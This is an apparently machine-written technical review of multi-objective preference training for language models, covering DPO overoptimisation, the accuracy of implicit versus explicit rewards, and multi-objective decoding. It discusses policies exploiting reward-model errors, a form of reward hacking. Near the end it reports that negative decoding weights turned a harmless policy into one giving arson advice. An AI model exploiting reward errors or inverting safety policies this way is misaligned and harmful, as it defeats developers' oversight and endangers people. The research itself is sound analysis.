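| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
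| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.70 | 3.00 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.693 | 1.10 | No upper limit |

The last row is a limit in which A and B shrink together, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. A policy that always gives C, the one response nobody has judged, fits the data as well as a policy that never gives it. This does no harm if C is excellent, but the data contain no information about C's quality.

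The starting policy in the first row also minimises the loss, so training on this example alone would not change it. In a language model, all responses share the same parameters, so updates from other pairs also change these probabilities. The contradictory pair counteracts only changes in the probability of A relative to B.

The loss does not fully determine the policy even when all the labels agree, because a dataset supplies at most one constraint per pair, while the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

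Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a small artificial setting with three choices at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained a recurrent network on three example sequences and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the training data, and often lowered the probability of both sequences in the pair. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently, as one would expect if many policies fit the data equally well.

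They also suggest a token-level cause. The probability a policy gives a token reflects the value of everything that could follow it, including continuations absent from the training data. When β is small, that value is close to that of the best continuation rather than an average over all of them, so one overrated continuation can make the token too likely. This would help explain why low-β policies deteriorate soonest, although the experiments do not isolate the effect.

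#### Conflicting objectives

Training on several objectives produces contradictory labels by design. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), for example, each comparison has a separate label for each objective. When the helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree and have equal weights, the weighted loss is exactly the loss in the three-response example. With unequal weights, the minimum moves to a different ratio between A and B, but the loss still doesn't determine the probability of C. In RACO's conciseness experiment, the two objectives disagreed on 60% of the pairs.

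Conflicts between objectives do not necessarily make overoptimisation worse, and they could even limit it. If the labels for a pair of responses always agree, DPO favours an ever wider gap between their implicit rewards. Disagreement makes the optimal gap finite, so a conflicting pair may change the policy less. No multi-objective experiment described here tests whether conflicts worsen overoptimisation.

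The closest experiments studied conflicting preferences but did not track how much probability went to unseen responses. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with DPO on data in which some pairs had opposite labels. The opposing terms in the loss offset one another, and the models learned the majority's preferences and did poorly on the minority's. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) varied the share of conflicting pairs and found that more conflict gave DPO soups a worse Pareto front. Each policy in a DPO soup learns from one objective's labels, so no single run contained the contradiction, and the damage probably arose when the policies were averaged.

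### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is to keep the policy near the reference model by raising β or stopping early, but both also limit the improvement. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* instead adapts the strength of the penalty during training. On a dialogue dataset, its best model beat the best DPO model across four values of β, and it performed better at a given KL divergence than a method that periodically updates the reference model.

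IPO's bounded margin has the most direct support, since Rafailov and colleagues compared it with DPO and SLiC on the same data. IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β. SLiC also stops rewarding a gap above 1 but behaved much like DPO, so IPO's pull back towards 1 may matter more than the limit. The bound is loose when β is small. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 means that the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have risen 22,000-fold. IPO also constrains only the gap, so, like DPO, it does not constrain the probability of C in the example. In the 27-sequence test, both methods moved probability to unseen sequences.

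A supervised term limits that freedom. It adds −c × log π(y⁺|x) to the loss, where c is a positive constant, and it falls as the preferred response becomes more likely. The last column of the table above shows the average of this term before multiplying by c. The average is smallest at (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the combined loss has a single best policy, which never gives C. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives such a term by looking for the best policy under an adversarial reward model, chosen to be as unfavourable as possible while still fitting the comparisons. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Meta's Llama models used the term with DPO to stabilise training.

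The survey also describes research in which making completions more probable did not improve a model and sometimes made it worse, so developers cannot simply increase c. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also examines the limitations of adding this term. The term creates a further difficulty when there are several objectives. In the helpfulness data, the preferred response to the serial-killer prompt is the full answer, so a supervised term on those labels would train the policy to write it, whereas under plain loss weighting the helpfulness label only raises that answer's probability relative to the refusal's.

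Another proposal is to change the measure of divergence. The chi-squared divergence is the average of ρ² under the reference model, minus 1, where ρ = π/π₀. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy concentrates on responses that are rare under the reference model. If a response goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5, it contributes 3.1 to the KL divergence and 250 to the chi-squared divergence. Adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty and repeating DPO's derivation changes the implicit reward from β log ρ to β(log ρ + ρ).

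Under the new formula, a policy can no longer lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair without affecting the loss. If ρ is 2 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the reward gap is 2.89β. Halving both probabilities reduces it to 2.14β, while the gap in DPO would stay at 1.39β. The new formula does not help with a perfectly contradictory pair, because two responses with equal ρ still have equal rewards however small ρ becomes. The evidence from language models is indirect. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses chi-squared divergence in reinforcement learning with a proxy reward, not in training on fixed pairs.

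The last group of remedies brings the training data closer to what the policy now generates. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) does this without new data, by reweighting the existing pairs to correct for the policy's drift and capping the weights. Reweighting cannot add judgements on responses that appear in none of the pairs. On a summarisation task, measured by a gold reward model, the method had the highest average win rate at every strength of regularisation and gained more for a given KL divergence than the other methods. Its best setting won about 92% of comparisons and also had the highest divergence, so a large KL divergence does not have to mean poor quality.

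If a policy drifts towards responses missing from its training pairs, new pairs sampled from it will contain those responses, and their labels will show whether the drift was an improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that repeated rounds of RLHF would reduce the errors that arise when the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, but not those that come from noise in the reward model. The same should hold for direct methods, which do better in some comparisons when they train on their own recent responses. If a reward model labels the new pairs, however, the policy can again learn to exploit that model's errors.

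### The missing warning signal

With DPO and loss weighting, training no longer pushes the policy towards responses that a separate reward model overrates. Biased labels remain a problem, as does the policy's drift towards responses that were never judged, and developers have fewer ways to notice either. The reward model's score in RLHF is also misleading, because it keeps rising after quality has started to fall, but developers can at least compare it with new human ratings of the same responses. With several reward models, they can also track each objective separately, as Yuan and colleagues did when they saw accuracy fall while format and length improved.

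The implicit reward cannot show whether responses are getting better or worse. Its average over the policy's own responses is the average of β log(π/π₀), which is exactly β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it grows as the policy moves away from that model even if the responses get worse. With several objectives, it also gives only one number for all of them. A developer who uses MODPO can still score new responses with the margin models, but these leave out the objective learned from pairs, and they would have scored the copied passages highly.

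Developers who use direct methods need an outside judge to score checkpoints from early in training, because the best one may come a quarter of the way through the data. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, and others use published reward models, which brings a learned scorer back into development. Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint from many runs is a mild form of best-of-n optimisation against that judge, so the final score should come from a different judge.

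## How accurately the implicit reward judges responses

The average implicit reward of a policy's own responses does not reveal how good they are, but the same score may still show which of two given responses people would prefer. MODPO depends on this when the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy serves as the margin reward. To measure how well it works, researchers train an explicit and an implicit reward on the same preference pairs. Both start from the same language model and minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how the network turns a prompt x and a response y into a score:

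explicit reward: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

implicit reward: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The hidden representation h(x, y) is the list of numbers the network computes after processing the whole prompt and response, and u is a list of trained weights, one for each number. The implicit reward instead uses the language model's ordinary output layer, which converts the hidden representation at each position into probabilities for the next token.

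Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

accuracy = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Random scores give an accuracy of about 0.5, and a reward that ranks every pair incorrectly has an accuracy of 0. The implicit reward omits the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, but this does not affect accuracy because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

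### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit reward with an explicit one on Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The two rewards fitted the training data about equally well. The explicit reward was ahead in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, they report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

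Two of those settings isolated how the test data differed from the training data. In one, Gemma-2B was trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but Llama-3-8B models wrote the responses and GPT-4 labelled them. The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in both settings.

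A few points of accuracy can matter if the reward is then used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then continued for two rounds on new responses. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when they used the explicit reward to choose the preferred responses, and to 11.1% when they used the implicit reward.

### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

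The two rewards are so similar that a consistent gap between them needs explaining. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed. For the explicit reward, a step on prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ changes the score of a new response y′ to a prompt x′ by

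η × g × h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻))

where η is the step size and g is the probability that the current reward assigns to the wrong choice. The new response gains if its representation is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Hidden representations largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of a preferred response should gain as well, even if the two have no words in common.

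The formula for the implicit reward compares every token of the new response with every token of the preferred and the rejected response. A token that matches one in the preferred response raises the new response's score if their contexts are similar. A token that differs from one in the preferred response can lower the score if their contexts are similar, most likely when either token would fit in the other's place. This happens because next-token probabilities add up to one, so making one suitable word more likely takes probability away from its synonyms. Comparisons with the rejected response have the opposite effect, so a matching token in a similar context lowers the score.

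Suppose a model can answer a question only with "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope", each with probability 25%, and the training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". The DPO loss depends on the ratio between these two probabilities, so a training step on the last layer raises the output score for "Yes", lowers the one for "No" and leaves the other two unchanged. If the changes are +1 and −1, the probability of "Yes" rises to 53%, that of "No" falls to 7%, and those of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall to 20%. The implicit reward of "Sure" therefore drops even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes", and it remains equal to that of "Nope". An explicit reward would rank "Sure" above "Nope" if the hidden representation of "Sure" is closer to that of "Yes".

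Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general when responses are one token long and the hidden representations are fixed. On pairs of responses that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training, even after it fits the training pairs perfectly. The explicit reward can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones. Under similar conditions, however, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same, according to a proof by Im and Li that Razin and colleagues cite.

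With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly, on training prompts and on new ones. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 1, but the implicit reward's fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones, which means it almost always preferred disagreement. Training on only eight responses makes their wording unusually easy to memorise, so this test shows that the effect exists but not how large it is on ordinary data.

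### Paraphrase, translation and new domains

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In one setting, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. To test new wording, they used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, which changes the tokens but keeps the meaning. To test new domains, they used RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, and the mathematics and code pairs from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). In the other setting, they trained on RewardMATH, then tested new wording on the RewardBench mathematics pairs and new domains on its code and chat pairs.

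| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

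The chat results only partly support the explanation. If the implicit reward's reliance on wording caused the whole gap, paraphrase and translation should have widened it, but the explicit reward's lead shrank from 10.6 points on ordinary held-out pairs to 6.3. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on ordinary pairs to the same cause, because those responses also express familiar kinds of content in new words. That is plausible, but it makes the chat results a weaker test of the explanation.

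The mathematics results fit much better. The two rewards were equally accurate on held-out pairs from RewardMATH, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance on similar problems from RewardBench. The explicit reward's accuracy of 0.988 on those problems does not prove that its scores depended on whether the mathematics was correct. Lambert and colleagues report that people wrote the correct solutions in that part of RewardBench and language models wrote the wrong ones, so a reward could do well by recognising how people write solutions.

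Under a change of domain, the implicit reward matched or beat the explicit one. Its advantage was almost 10 points after chat training, but neither reward did much better than guessing after mathematics training. Razin and colleagues leave explaining the advantage to future work. It does not contradict the earlier results of Lin and colleagues, who tested no mathematics or code, but it shows that implicit rewards are not always worse on unfamiliar data. The two groups disagree about held-out pairs from the training dataset, where Lin and colleagues found no overall difference. Lin and colleagues used different models and averaged over three datasets, which could explain the disagreement, as could the choice of training settings.

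Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the gap. The implicit reward uses the representations at every token, some of which occur before the meaning of the response is clear, so they trained explicit rewards on all of these representations too. They also trained implicit rewards without a reference model. Neither difference explained the gap. A third type of reward, the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good, behaved like the explicit reward.

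### Judging without being able to generate

Some researchers had suggested a different reason for the gap. Raising a response's implicit reward means making the policy more likely to write that response, relative to the reference model. In many tasks, writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one, so the implicit reward would seem harder to learn.

Razin and colleagues show that this argument fails for ranking accuracy, because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how large it is. Suppose a new policy multiplies the reference model's probability for every correct response by the same factor greater than one, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. Every correct response then has a higher implicit reward than every incorrect one. A reward gap of δ requires a factor of e^(δ/β), which is about 22,000 if δ is 1 and β is 0.1.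 If the reference model writes a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the new policy can rank all responses perfectly and still write a correct one only about once in 45 million attempts.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known efficient method always finds one. Each prompt described a network. The preferred response was a valid route, and the rejected response was not. With Pythia-1B, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. The same policy generated no valid routes, even for the networks in its training data.

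The result concerns only how well the implicit reward judges responses. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of generation may still make a DPO-trained policy worse than one from RLHF. The result also doesn't rule out that implicit rewards need more data on some tasks. Shi, Song and colleagues had constructed a two-token task where they do, though Razin and colleagues object that the construction needs an unusual form of reward model and an estimation method designed for that particular reward.

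### Benchmarks of published models

Benchmark results for published models are mixed, partly because few benchmarks compare models trained on the same data. For RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues scored more than 80 models, using the implicit reward for those trained with DPO. The best explicit reward model scored 89.0 overall and the best DPO-trained model 77.4. The difference was larger on test sets from older preference datasets, which cover helpfulness, summaries and online discussions. Among the top 20 models, explicit reward models ranked 71% to 75% of the response pairs in these sets correctly, and DPO-trained models 48% to 56%. Some of the explicit models were trained on data from the same sources, but Starling-RM-34B was not and still ranked 71% correctly.

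The models differed in size, starting point and training data, and developers had mostly built the DPO-trained ones to write responses rather than judge them. Some DPO-trained models still did very well on adversarial pairs where the rejected response answers a slightly different prompt. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked 84% of those pairs correctly, compared with 68% for the best explicit reward model overall and 31% for Starling-RM-34B.

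A better-controlled comparison found the opposite. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared an explicit reward model with a DPO-trained one for each of four preference datasets, using 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 2.5 series. The benchmark includes subtle errors and varies the length and formatting of responses, so a reward that simply favors polished-looking responses cannot score well.

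| Training dataset | Explicit reward | Implicit reward | DPO policy's log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher on all four datasets. This may be compatible with the results of Razin and colleagues, because two of the benchmark's four domains are mathematics and code, where they also found the implicit reward ahead after training on chat data. The implicit reward's sensitivity to individual tokens could also help with subtle errors. In one pair from RM-Bench, the wrong response differs from the right one only in explaining Schrödinger's cat by "quantum entanglement" instead of "quantum superposition".

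The last column shows the effect of removing the reference model. The score is then the likelihood that the policy would write the response, which favours short responses and common phrases whatever their quality. Accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points and was below chance for two of the datasets. A DPO-trained policy published without its reference model therefore loses most of its value as a judge.

Explicit rewards again did better on the newest benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Each request in it suits one of four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery or a casual explanation for teenagers. The paper compares two 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models built on the same base. The explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and picked the best of the four responses 39.3% of the time. The implicit reward of the DPO-trained model scored 55.4%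 and 31.1%, not far above the 50% and 25% expected from guessing.

Zhou and Li also reworded each request and checked whether the ranking of the four responses stayed the same. DPO-trained models had no clear disadvantage on this test. Two of them gave identical rankings for all three versions of a request 56% and 59% of the time, while five explicit reward models ranged from 49% to 60%. This agrees with the theory, since rewording a prompt doesn't change the tokens of the responses.

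### Errors that differ between objectives

If implicit rewards depend more on wording, their accuracy may vary by objective. Refusals often reuse a few stock phrases, so an implicit reward could learn much about harmlessness from those phrases. Factual accuracy and relevance depend instead on what a response means in relation to its prompt. This is an inference from the results of Razin and colleagues, who did not test objectives separately.

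Such a difference would distort the trade-off that a developer set with the weights. In the serial-killer example, the refusal leads by 4 on harmlessness and trails by 2 on helpfulness, so with equal weights it wins by 1. If an implicit harmlessness reward gave an unusually worded refusal a lead of only 1, the full answer would win by 0.5, although neither the weights nor the harm had changed. Stock phrases can also raise a refusal's score when no refusal is needed. On RewardBench, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored the refusal higher for 93% of dangerous requests, but ranked only 42% of pairs correctly when a harmless request contained an alarming word. Explicit reward models can have the same fault or its opposite, depending on their training data. UltraRM-13B ranked 95% of those harmless pairs correctly but scored the refusal higher for only 18% of the dangerous requests.

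Implicit and explicit margin rewards worked about equally well in MODPO, but the safety experiment in which Zhou and colleagues compared them was an easy test for the implicit reward. BeaverTails labels the same pairs for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the margin model mostly scored responses it had already trained on. The explicit alternative was also only a linear layer. The result is good evidence that either form works when both objectives' labels cover the same responses. If a developer's harmlessness labels come from a different dataset, the margin model would have to score new wording, and an explicit model seems the safer choice.

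#### Interference inside one reward model

Explicit reward models can also be less accurate when a single model has to learn several objectives. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small explicit reward models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families on helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or a mixture of both. The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. On helpfulness tasks, the mixed model got right 57% of the test items that at least one specialised model got right. On harmlessness tasks, the figure was 62%.

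These averages hide the fact that mixing the data did far more damage on some harmlessness tasks than on the helpfulness tasks. Across the 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models averaged 50.3% accuracy and the helpfulness models 51.3%, so adding harmlessness data lowered their accuracy only slightly. The harmlessness models preferred a refusal to a dangerous answer in 96% of cases, but the mixed models kept only 43% of the specialised models' correct judgments on that task, which implies an accuracy of roughly 45% at most. On simpler tasks, such as refusing offensive requests, they kept 87%. Some tasks showed no loss from mixing or no gain from specialising. For instance, on the adversarial chat pairs where the rejected response answers a different prompt, the harmlessness models scored 74% and the helpfulness models 23%.

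Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the conflict to individual neurons. They identified the 10% of neurons most active on each objective's data and found that almost half were the same for both. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model shifted its scores in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness or a harmlessness model. The models are tiny by current standards, and larger networks may have more room to keep the objectives separate.

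MORLHF's separate reward models avoid this interference, as does MODPO when it learns harmlessness in a separate run. Loss weighting trains one network on both sets of labels, so the same interference could affect its implicit reward, though Tanwar and Atanasova tested only explicit rewards. Giving one model a separate output for each objective doesn't guarantee separation. Liu, Yao and colleagues examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness score clearly distinguished good responses from bad ones on safety prompts, but the scores for the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

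Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect errors in the size of the gap between two responses' scores, which matter when a method adds scores together. Tanwar and Atanasova found that even when a mixed model ranked a pair correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised models. Razin and colleagues found smaller gaps for implicit rewards than for explicit ones in every test, after adjusting for the overall spread of each reward's scores. If an objective's gaps are too small, it has less influence than its weight suggests, both in MODPO's margin and in MORLHF's weighted sum. Developers who combine rewards therefore need to check gap sizes as well as accuracy on each objective.

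## What a separate reward model can be reused for, and what can be recovered without one

After reinforcement learning with MORLHF, a developer still has a reward model for each objective and can use it to score responses unrelated to the original training run. Loss weighting leaves only the policy and the reference model. The implicit reward computed from these two models can replace a reward model in some jobs, but it combines all the objectives into one number.

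### Uses of a reward model after training

The simplest way to reuse separate reward models is best-of-n sampling. Zhou and colleagues included it as a baseline, scoring each candidate answer by the weighted sum of the learned rewards. The weights can change from one user to the next without training, but each answer requires n generations.

Reward models can also steer a response while the model is still writing it. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, did this with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. At each step, their method takes the most probable next tokens, extends each one into a longer continuation, and picks the token with the highest value of

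log-probability of the text so far + λ × reward of the continuation

where λ sets how much the reward counts. The table gives the share of harmless or helpful responses on HarmfulQ, a set of harmful questions, and on prompts from the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset.

| Method | Harmless (HarmfulQ) | Harmless (HH-RLHF) | Helpful (HH-RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
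| Ranking finished candidates by harmlessness | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Steering by harmlessness | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Steering by helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Steering by a reward covering both | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Ranking finished candidates hardly changed the result on HarmfulQ, perhaps because the candidates were so similar that none was safe. Steering was much more effective, though it slows generation. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in mathematics, where a scorer chose among several candidates for each step of a solution. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.9%, while the best directly trained model in their comparison reached 73.5%. Scoring the candidates took about four times as long as picking one at random.

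Separate rewards also help a developer trace a failure to one objective. In the table, steering by helpfulness alone cut the share of harmless answers on HarmfulQ from 43% to 20%. A developer who saw such a drop could find its source by switching rewards off one at a time. Separate scores can also help explain a single bad response, such as a full answer to the serial-killer prompt. If the harmlessness model scores that answer well below the refusal, the fault lies in the weights, the helpfulness model or the training. If it scores the answer higher, the harmlessness model is wrong. A blended implicit reward would probably be higher for the full answer in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

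MORLHF computes a score for each objective during training, so each one can be tracked separately without extra computation. Separate curves like these revealed the collapse in accuracy in Yuan, Fan and colleagues' mathematics run.

Reward models are useful for preparing data as well. Shen and colleagues used trained scorers to label some of the preference pairs for their own direct method. For filtering, one of Agnihotri and colleagues' baselines kept only the pairs on which two reward models agreed. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes filtering of this kind as a way to shift training data towards better outputs without optimising the reward itself. (It calls the filter an "implicit reward", a different use of the term from DPO's.)

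A developer can also train a second policy on the same reward models. Shi, Chen and colleagues downloaded small reward models that score helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and used PPO to train a separate 7-billion-parameter policy on each. They reused these reward models to train MORLHF policies on weighted pairs of objectives. Each new weighting required another reinforcement learning run, but no new labels or reward models.

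### Separating a blended reward

An ideal policy trained on two objectives has the implicit reward L = β log(π / π₀). For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in L is the weighted sum of the differences in r₁ and r₂. In the serial-killer example, with weights of ½ each, L is 1 higher for the refusal because it scores 4 higher on harmlessness and 2 lower on helpfulness. L would also be 1 higher if the refusal scored 1 higher on both, so L alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

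A second ideal policy with different weights supplies a second equation. With weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and leaving out the terms that depend only on the prompt,

L₁ = 0.8r₁ + 0.2r₂ and L₂ = 0.2r₁ + 0.8r₂

Solving these gives

r₁ = (0.8L₁ − 0.2L₂) / 0.6 and r₂ = (0.8L₂ − 0.2L₁) / 0.6

In the example, r₁ is helpfulness and r₂ is harmlessness. The full answer scores 0.8 higher than the refusal in L₁ and 2.8 lower in L₂, and the formulas recover the original differences of 2 in helpfulness and −4 in harmlessness. The method extends to N objectives if there are N policies whose weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no vector is a linear combination of the others.

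This is a derivation under ideal assumptions. It requires each policy to be exactly optimal for its weighted sum, and real implicit rewards contain errors, which the subtraction enlarges. If L₁ and L₂ have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in r₁ is larger by a factor of

√(0.8² + 0.2²) / 0.6 ≈ 1.4

With weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the divisor falls to 0.2 and the factor rises to 3.6, because two similar policies contain little information about how the objectives differ. An error that both policies share, such as a bias toward long responses, appears in both recovered rewards at its original size.

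With MODPO, a developer who has kept the margin models needs only one policy to recover the reward for objective k, which MODPO learned from preference pairs. The developer subtracts the margin models' weighted scores from the policy's implicit reward and divides the result by wₖ, the weight on objective k. The division also multiplies any error in the policy's implicit reward by 1/wₖ, which is 5 for a weight of 0.2.

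The formulas do not work for loss weighting, which averages win rates rather than adding scores. On the serial-killer pair, they would return about 1.7 and −2.2 instead of 2 and −4. If both objectives' labels cover the same pairs, the developer could instead turn each gap into a win rate with σ, solve for the two separate win rates, and turn those back into gaps. Large gaps would be hard to recover. The full answer wins only 1.8% of harmlessness comparisons, so an error of two percentage points could make the estimated win rate negative, which could not be converted back into a gap.

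### Multi-objective decoding

A developer who trains one policy per objective gets a separate implicit reward for each without solving any equations. The developer can also combine these policies to generate text under any weights, without further training. Shi, Chen and colleagues do this with multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, MOD takes the probability each policy assigns to a candidate token, raises it to the power of that policy's weight, and multiplies the results across policies. It then picks the token with the highest product.

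When applied to whole responses, this rule gives exactly the policy that MORLHF is meant to produce, because it adds up the weighted rewards. It is only an approximation when applied one token at a time, because a token's exact probability also depends on how far the policies agree about what should follow it. Accounting for that would require a sum over every possible continuation. Suppose a helpful policy and a harmless policy, weighted equally, both start their response with "Here" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. After "Here", the helpful policy gives instructions 99% of the time, and the harmless policy lists sources of support 99% of the time. After "Sorry", they agree completely. MOD picks "Here", but in the exact calculation "Sorry" has a probability of 77%, because the disagreement after "Here" multiplies the value of "Here" by 2 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.2.

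#### Why averaging parameters can fail

Parameter averaging lacks even the whole-response guarantee. Shi, Chen and colleagues prove this with a small network that multiplies two layers together. Averaging three specialised versions with shares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ gives the three possible responses scores of λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². For objective weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal policy needs scores that rise in steps of 1/3. Squares can't be negative, so the lowest possible scores are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which require shares of at least 0, 0.58 and 0.82. Those add up to about 1.4, but the shares have to sum to one.

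Parameter averaging can also fail in real language models. An attention layer uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so reversing the sign of both leaves the model's output unchanged. But averaging the reversed model's parameters with those of an ordinary model can cancel the matrices out. When Shi, Chen and colleagues reversed these signs in the last two layers of one question-answering policy, parameter averaging performed noticeably worse than MOD, which was unaffected because it uses only the policies' predictions.

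#### Results and costs

On the assistant task with three equally weighted objectives, MOD's average reward was 0.44 and parameter averaging's was 0.39, a gain of 12.8%. The percentage is hard to interpret because the reward scale has no natural zero. MOD also scored higher at six of the other nine mixed weightings, while parameter averaging scored higher at three, all with a helpfulness weight of at least 0.4. Surprisingly, the policy trained on humour alone averaged 0.66 across the three objectives, higher than either combination. This makes the 12.8% gain less impressive, although the theory allows for it because the ideal policy also has to stay near the reference model.

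On BeaverTails, MOD generally did better than DPO soups and slightly worse than MODPO. It avoids MODPO's separate training run for each weight vector, but each answer takes more compute because every policy has to predict every token. All the policies also have to be in memory, which takes 42 GB for three 7-billion-parameter models unless they are adapters on one shared network.

The policies must share a tokenizer (the system that splits text into tokens) but can differ in architecture and size. Shi, Chen and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination solved 45.1% of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and produced much less toxic text. With nearly equal weights, it solved only 22.0%. A developer may need to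 try several weightings, but each trial requires only generating new text, without further training.

MOD also accepts negative weights, which reverse an objective. With a weight of 5 on the helpful policy and −4 on the harmless one, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave enthusiastic advice on arson. Anyone with both policies could therefore use the harmless one to produce harmful text without training a harmful model. Parameter averaging produced only a repeated word at these weights.

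### Separate output heads in one network

Training a single network with a separate output layer, or head, for each objective reduces the memory that MOD needs. Shen and colleagues call this Multi-Action-Head DPO (MAH-DPO). All heads start as slightly altered copies of the original output layer. Each preference pair then trains the shared network and the head for that pair's objective, such as helpfulness or honesty. The loss is a weighted sum of the heads' DPO losses. To generate text, MAH-DPO takes a weighted average of the heads' raw outputs for each token, which is MOD's rule applied inside one network.

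The developer can therefore change the weights after training. With two heads, generation took 13% longer and used 7% more memory than with one. The extra memory was about 1 GB, compared with 14 GB for a second 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Task and measure | MODPO | DPO soup | MAH-DPO, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| Mathematics: engagement | 0.737 | 0.735 | 0.873 |
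| General chat: helpfulness | 0.618 | 0.613 | 0.639 |
| General chat: honesty | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.369 |
| General chat: truthfulness | 0.233 | 0.215 | 0.248 |

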